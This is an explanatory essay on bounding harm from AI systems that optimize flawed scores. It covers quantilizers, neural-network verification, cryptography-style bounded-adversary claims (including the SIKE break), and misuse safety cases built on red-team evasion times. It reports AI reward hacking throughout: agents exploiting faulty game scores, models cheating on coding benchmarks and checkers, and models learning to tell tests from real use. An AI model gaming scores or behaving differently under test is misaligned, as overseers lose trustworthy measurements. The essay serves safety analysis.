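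Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games with faulty scores. In the first, a car earned points for being far to the right, so an ordinary optimizer parked it on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish. In the second, a one-legged robot earned points for leaning forward, and the optimizer made it fall over. In the third, a pinball game, the optimizer trapped the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers had a better true score than the optimizer in all three games. But they clearly beat imitation of human players only with the robot, when *q* was 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. Only the pinball game met the conditions for the theoretical guarantee. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained on the best human attempts, so they only approximated the method that Taylor analysed. One participant in a discussion on the newsletter of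 Forethought, a research organization, calls how to train a quantilizer an open problem.

Even so, quantilizers handle missing actions better than the other two arguments do. If no clerk ever sends the command that alters the clock, the quantilizer will never send it, even if nobody knows that the command exists. Designers need a model of the environment to rank the schedules, but errors in that ranking can't break the bound on harm. The bound can fail if the environment changes after they measure the base rate. If a software update makes a routine command reset the clock, the clerks' clean record is no longer evidence that the command is safe.

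### What verification of neural networks can prove

Many modern objectives contain a neural network, such as a model trained to predict which answers people will approve. To apply the separation argument to one of these, designers would have to prove that the network gives a low score to every bad input. A *neural-network verifier* takes a network, a region of possible inputs and a condition on the output, and tries to prove that the condition holds throughout the region. If it succeeds, no optimizer confined to that region can find an exception.

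The leading tools use a method related to the weighted sums above. Many networks are made of units that output their input *z* if it is positive and zero otherwise. If *z* must lie between −1 and 3, the output is never more than 0.75(*z* + 1), so a tool can replace the unit's bend with that straight line. Combining such lines across the whole network gives an upper bound on the final output. If the bound is too loose, the tool splits the problem into cases, such as *z* positive and *z* negative, and bounds each one. The number of cases can grow exponentially, as the worst-case results suggest.

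An annual competition shows how much these tools have improved. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and eleven submitted tools in 2026. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 questions about a set of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). They proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. When researchers first posed these questions, some runs took days and others never finished.

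Those networks have about 13,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) and only five inputs. Image classifiers are harder to verify. One set of tests checked whether changing each colour value in a picture by a tiny amount could change the network's answer. The leading tool had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 checks across six classifiers and ran out of time on 2,994 (5%). For the hardest classifier, it ran out of time on 14%. One of the six labelled 83.5% of the test pictures correctly, but the tool could prove the answer stable for only 66.0%.

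The competition's largest network has 138 million parameters, but some of the questions about it involve changing only a single pixel. The two networks built like small versions of modern language models have at most 76,000 parameters and three layers, and they process tiny images. Frontier language models are vastly larger, so these methods are far from proving anything comparable about a whole one. They are more likely to help with a small scoring network that has few inputs.

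Some proofs already cover every situation in a bounded space, not just small changes to particular examples. One set of tests checks whether small networks correctly certify that a control system will stay safe from every state in the space. Three tools settled all 12 questions and found that half of the certificates were wrong. Testing sample states might have missed those failures.

Like other proofs, these may not hold in practice if the environment model is wrong. In a test of drone stability, a small neural network models the drone's motion, so the proof applies to the real drone only as far as that network is accurate. In a test of chatbot filters, the proofs cover a filter with about 4,000 parameters, but not the much larger language model that turns each sentence into the filter's 30 input numbers. A sentence whose numbers fall outside the region the tool checked could still get past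 the filter.

The verifiers make mistakes too. The competition deducted 150 points for a wrong answer and gave 10 for a right one, yet the tool that came fourth gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. Some errors may come from rounding, because many tools model exact arithmetic while real networks round their numbers. Human testers can help by planting faults, much as the IT department could plant exploits for the nurse. One set of tests hides counterexamples that are hard to find with ordinary searches, and another turns logical formulas with known answers into networks.

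A better remedy would be for each tool to produce a proof that a simple program could check, as the nurse can check the weights 2, 0 and 1. A counterexample is already easy to check by running the network on it. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring proofs when a tool reports that no counterexample exists is a longer-term goal.

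## Claims limited to a stated adversary

Few objectives have proofs that cover every optimizer. For the rest, designers can make a *bounded-adversary claim*, which holds only against optimizers within stated limits. Cryptographers have relied on such claims for decades, and their successes and failures show what it takes to support one.

### The five parts of the claim

A bounded-adversary claim states which class of optimizers it covers, what resources they may use, what access and environment they have, how severe an exploit it excludes, and how likely the claim is to be wrong. Suppose the hospital now takes arrival times from a device at the door, and its testers have searched for exploits and found none. The managers might then claim:

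> The adversary is any language model released before October 2026 and not trained on the waiting-time score. It makes at most 1,000 attempts of an hour each and can send only the 40 commands on the IT department's list. It will not find a schedule that scores above 75 and makes any patient wait an hour longer than reordering the queue would. The probability that this claim is false is at most 10%.

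The 10% could come from the earlier calculation, in which a clean result from testers who would find an exploit nine times in ten lowered the chance that one exists from 50% to 9%. The table shows what can happen if the managers leave any part vague.

| Part | Vague version | How the claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| Class of optimizers | "Current AI models" | The supplier trains the model further on the score, and the new version finds an exploit that the tested one did not |
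| Resources | "Reasonable effort" | The testers made 50 attempts, but the system makes a million and finds an exploit that works once in 10,000 |
| Access and environment | "Normal access" | A software update adds a command that edits arrival times |
| Severity of exploit | "Serious exploits" | The managers mean patients left waiting for hours, but the supplier means deaths |
| Probability of error | "We are confident" | The testers mean 70%, the managers assume 99%, and the hospital switches on a system it would otherwise have kept off |

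A claim that specifies all five parts can still be false, but readers can tell which events would refute it and which would fall outside it. If a model that makes a million attempts finds an exploit, the hospital's claim may still be true because it doesn't cover that model.

### What supports such claims in cryptography

The simplest example is a cipher with a secret key of 128 random bits. An attacker who tries 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2¹²⁸ possible keys finds the right one with probability 2⁻²⁸, or about one in 268 million. A computer a million times faster could try about 2¹²⁰ keys in the same time, and would find the right one with a probability of about one in 256.

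This calculation assumes that no method works much better than trying keys. Cryptographers support such assumptions in several ways. For example, NIST, the US standards agency, has run a public competition since 2016 to choose encryption methods that could withstand quantum computers.

Cryptographers define an attack as a game with exact rules. For *key establishment*, in which two parties agree on a secret key, the attacker sees an encrypted key and a string that is either that key or random bits, and has to guess which. The attacker may also have any other encrypted message decrypted. The scheme is secure if no attacker within the stated limits does noticeably better than chance.

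The rules are precise enough for very rare failures to count. *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2025) describes a class of weak keys that researchers found in a candidate called BIKE. These keys made decryption fail at an average rate of at least 2⁻¹¹⁷, or roughly once in 10³⁵ attempts, which was enough to defeat BIKE's security claim. BIKE's designers changed the decryption method, but NIST chose a rival, HQC, partly because its security analysis was more mature.

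The next step is a *reduction*, a proof that anyone who could win the game could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. Confidence in the scheme then depends on confidence that the problem is hard, but the proof may guarantee less security than the problem's difficulty suggests. If turning an attack into a solution multiplies the work by 2²⁰, a problem that takes 2¹²⁸ steps guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2¹⁰⁸.

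Designers also leave a margin for faster computers. An attacker who can try 2¹⁰⁰ keys today would need 28 doublings of computing power to try all 2¹²⁸.

Finally, the scheme has to survive years of public attack. Alagic and colleagues attribute confidence in Classic McEliece, another candidate, mostly to the long record of the 1978 scheme it builds on. Researchers found most of the attack improvements that matter in practice more than 30 years ago. But recent progress on a different line of attack has made NIST less inclined to treat Classic McEliece as an especially cautious choice.

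### How SIKE failed

In July 2022, after three rounds of evaluation, NIST kept four key-establishment candidates under study, including SIKE, which is based on a protocol David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022) describes how two people use it to create a shared key. Each takes a secret walk through an enormous network whose points are elliptic curves and publishes the endpoint. Each then repeats their walk from the other's endpoint, and both arrive at the same place, which gives them the key. The method also requires them to publish some extra information about their walks.

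On 30 July 2022, *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2022) showed how to recover the secret walk from that extra information, using a theorem Ernst Kani had published in 1997. Decru had been trying to build on the protocol rather than break it, and Castryck said the attack took them a day or two to work out once they realized the theorem applied.

Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, gives running times for the original program. The categories are NIST's levels of security.

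| Version of SIKE | Security category | Time to break |
|---|---|---|
| SIKEp434 | 1 | About an hour |
| SIKEp503 | 2 | About 2 hours |
| SIKEp610 | 3 | About 8 hours |
| SIKEp751 | 5 | About 20 hours |

The program also solved a smaller version, for which Microsoft had offered a $50,000 prize, in under five minutes on a single processor core. A later version of the program broke SIKEp434 in about ten minutes.

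NIST's category 1 is meant to be at least as hard to break as a cipher with a 128-bit key, and category 5 at least as hard as one with a 256-bit key. By that standard, the strongest version of SIKE should have been about 2¹²⁸ times as hard to break as the weakest, but breaking it took only about 20 times as long. The attack didn't depend on trying keys faster, and its running time grows only polynomially with key size, so longer keys would not have helped much.

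Castryck and Decru's attack was within the limits of what SIKE was supposed to withstand. The assumption that recovering the secret walk was hard was wrong. A number like 2⁻²⁸ is the chance that an attack succeeds if the assumptions hold. It leaves out the chance that they are false, which nobody knows how to calculate and which turned out to matter far more for SIKE. When the hospital's managers state a probability of error, it has to include both chances.

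NIST chooses schemes that rely on different hard problems so that one discovery won't break all its standards. SIKE's designers acknowledged the break, and NIST removed the scheme. Proposed patches either failed or had weaknesses of their own. But the attack doesn't apply to many related schemes, because they don't publish the extra information. In the previous round, another cryptographer had broken a scheme called Rainbow in a weekend, also by approaching the underlying problem in a new way. The competition exposed the weaknesses in both schemes before they came into general use, so public attack worked, though the SIKE break came eleven years after Jao and De Feo's proposal.

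### Which supports exist for AI objectives

Designers can already define a fairly precise game for some objectives. Zeng and colleagues did so by fixing the checkers, the number of attempts and what the attacking model could read. Deciding whether the attacker has won is harder. In cryptography, the attacker either guesses correctly or doesn't, but the hospital has to ask its managers whether they would reject a schedule.

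Nobody has a reduction for an objective like the waiting-time score. The worst-case results about maximizers don't provide one, because the hospital's own score may still be easy to exploit. Cryptographers avoid this by choosing keys at random, which reliably gives them hard problems.

If an exploit exists, a limit on computing power alone can't exclude every program that uses it. For example, if altering the hospital's clock is an exploit, a very short program can send the command to alter it using almost no computing power. A cipher avoids this problem because its owner picks a random key after the attacker's program is written, and can replace the key if it leaks. An objective has no secret key, so the hospital's claim has to be limited to optimizers that search in particular ways, rather than covering all optimizers with a given amount of computing power. The claim becomes weaker when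 someone invents a new way to search.

Margins are also difficult to define, because an AI system's capability isn't one number. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call current performance "jagged", meaning leading systems do well on some difficult tasks and fail on simpler ones. The program that beat KataGo was a poor Go player overall. In Zeng and colleagues' final test, reading the checker's code made Opus 5 about five times as successful at cheating, although the model was the same. In cryptography, doubling an attacker's computing power doubles the number of keys it can try, but nobody knows how much more computing power would help Opus 5 as much as reading the code did.

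Public attack is the kind of support designers could borrow most easily. They could publish an objective with a test copy of its environment and pay people for exploits. Popular benchmarks already get something like this, since many developers run their models on them. But a hospital's scoring rule might have only a handful of testers, and the models that could attack it have existed for only months. Publishing the rule would also help anyone who wanted to exploit it, though secrecy offers little protection if the system pursuing the score can read the rule anyway.

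### A safety case built on measured effort

The most developed example of a bounded claim about AI concerns misuse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help someone cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

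The claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise expected harm above a threshold. It covers only attempts lasting more than two weeks by novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The novices use the assistant through the developer's own service, which refuses dangerous requests, screens messages and bans suspicious accounts.

To measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, the developer hires a red team and gives it a set of harmful requests that experts consider representative. The developer records how many of these requests each tester gets answered as they spend more time. When a tester would have lost an account, the developer lets them keep it so their work isn't interrupted, and adds the time it would take to get a new one to their recorded time. The developer measures that time separately.

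An *uplift model* then turns these times into an estimate of risk. Suppose a novice needs answers to 60 requests and can make two a day. Without safeguards, this takes 30 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 45 days, the novice is as likely to succeed after 75 days as they would otherwise have been after 30. The expected harm per year is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the average damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long novices are willing to keep trying. The uplift is the value of *R* with the assistant minus its value without it.

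Suppose safeguards raise the time a novice needs for a one-in-ten chance of success from 30 days to 75. If ten novices try each year, and 40% would persist for 30 days but only 5% for 75, the safeguards lower the expected number of successes from 0.4 a year to 0.05, ignoring shorter attempts. These numbers are invented, and the real ones would depend heavily on expert judgment. Clymer and colleagues describe their own model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They make conservative choices to account for this, but warn that too much caution would produce false alarms.

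The argument depends on the testers being better attackers than the novices they stand in for. The developer hires them for their skill at evading safeguards, pays them well for success, and gives them at least the resources a novice would have. If testers like these need months to get past the safeguards, novices will probably need at least as long. The hospital's testers, by contrast, stand in for a system that searches better than they do. Its managers could measure how long a nurse takes to find an exploit, but the system might find one faster.

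The red team's advantage over novices is also limited, because one of many users may find a trick that the red team missed and share it with the others. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep working after release, searching social media and black markets for new tricks. They allow the developer one month to respond when its estimates show risk approaching the threshold. In a simulation, risk took three months to cross the threshold after every safeguard suddenly stopped working, so one month was fast enough. Both figures depend on the example's assumptions, and Clymer and colleagues say the method would not work for harms that someone could cause within a few days.

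### Google DeepMind's view of stress tests

A month earlier, in April 2025, Google DeepMind proposed in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* to write a detailed argument that its safeguards are sufficient, identify the assumptions behind it, and have a red team look for flaws in them. If the testers can cause a harmless stand-in for the harm, the safeguards need strengthening. If they can't, the company considers it naive to conclude that nobody else could, partly because a real attacker may put in much more effort.

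To compensate, Google DeepMind would give its testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a deliberately weakened version of them. It would also separate the testers from the people who build the safeguards, to reduce shared blind spots. The hospital could do the same by giving the nurse the scoring program's code and permission to use any command in a test copy. If she still found nothing, that would be better evidence than finding nothing through the scheduling screen, but it would not show how her advantages compare with the system's greater ability. Google DeepMind similarly acknowledges that red teaming can measure how hard it is to get at a dangerous capability, but that more research is needed to relate that difficulty to overall risk. Clymer and colleagues' uplift model is one attempt to relate the two for novices.

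Google DeepMind also limits which optimizers its approach has to withstand. It plans for capabilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale and leaves more powerful systems for later. This relies on what it calls *approximate continuity*, the assumption that general capabilities won't make large jumps if inputs such as computing power and research effort increase gradually.

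The assumption may hold for general capabilities and still fail for a particular exploit. Between GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, cheating on SWE-bench Pro went from rare to common. SIKE went from unbroken to broken in a few days with no change in the available computers.

### How long a margin lasts

Cryptographic claims are made for a limited period. AQtive Guard's *Cryptographic keylengths* (2025) reproduces a table from NIST's 2020 guidelines, which accepted 112-bit security for protecting data until the end of 2030 and required at least 128 bits after that. Such a schedule is possible because security in bits directly measures how much work the known attacks take.

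Suppose the hospital's testers use a model that can complete tasks eight times as long as the hospital's scheduling system can. If the length of task that new systems can complete doubles every four months, and the hospital always installs the newest, its scheduling system will catch up with the testers' model in a year. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. That is at least a threefold increase, so the length doubled at least once every seven and a half months or so. At that rate, catching up would take just under two years, but the true rate may well have been faster because the ten-minute figure is only an upper limit.

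Even an accurate doubling time would be a poor guide to exploits, because task length measures how long a person would need to do a job properly. Exploits are often quick to carry out, and the difficult part is noticing that they are possible. When an exploit does take many steps, a small improvement at each step can greatly raise the chance of finding it. In the earlier example of a nine-step exploit, a system that got each step right 12.6% of the time instead of 10% would find the exploit about eight times as often, since 1.26⁹ is about 8. That improvement might barely change the measured task length, but it would erase an eightfold margin in the chance of finding the exploit.

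Cryptographers can't control who attacks a cipher or with what computer, but the hospital decides which system pursues its score. If it keeps the model it tested and gives it no new tools, the release of a better model elsewhere doesn't reduce its safety margin. Elapsed time matters more if the supplier updates the model automatically, if the system keeps learning from the score, or if the objective is a public benchmark that new models attempt as soon as they appear. Google DeepMind's assumption places no limit on how quickly capabilities improve in calendar time, which suggests that developers would do better to repeat their tests after a set increase in computing power or research effort than after a set number of months.

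### Which events should void a claim

Clymer and colleagues regard a safety case as something developers keep revising rather than a certificate they earn once. The hospital's claim should likewise lapse on a fixed date, and earlier if any of these things happens:

- The supplier replaces the model or trains it further, especially on the waiting-time score.
- The system gets more attempts, time or computing power than the claim allows.
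- The IT department changes the records software or the account's permissions, or staff change a procedure that affects recorded times.
- Someone finds an exploit that the testers missed, whether at this hospital or at another with a similar score.
- Researchers publish a new method of searching for exploits.
- Evidence appears against an assumption behind the tests.

An exploit at another hospital doesn't prove that this one has the same fault. After the SIKE attack, it was urgent to check whether related schemes published the same extra information, and many did not. The managers could likewise check whether their own score has the feature that made the exploit possible, and restore the claim if it doesn't.

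Changes in assumptions are easier to overlook, because nothing at the hospital has changed. Clymer and colleagues argue that the model behaves in tests as it does in use, partly on the evidence that language models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues were reporting that it had become more common for models to tell tests apart from real use. This doesn't refute the safety case, because a model can recognize a test without behaving deceptively in it, but a developer relying on the safety case would have to defend that step again.

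The managers also need to decide in advance what happens when the claim lapses. Clymer and colleagues' imaginary developer can take a month to respond because the harm it worries about takes novices much longer to cause. A bad schedule can harm patients the same day, so the hospital should go back to its clerks' schedules before repeating the tests.
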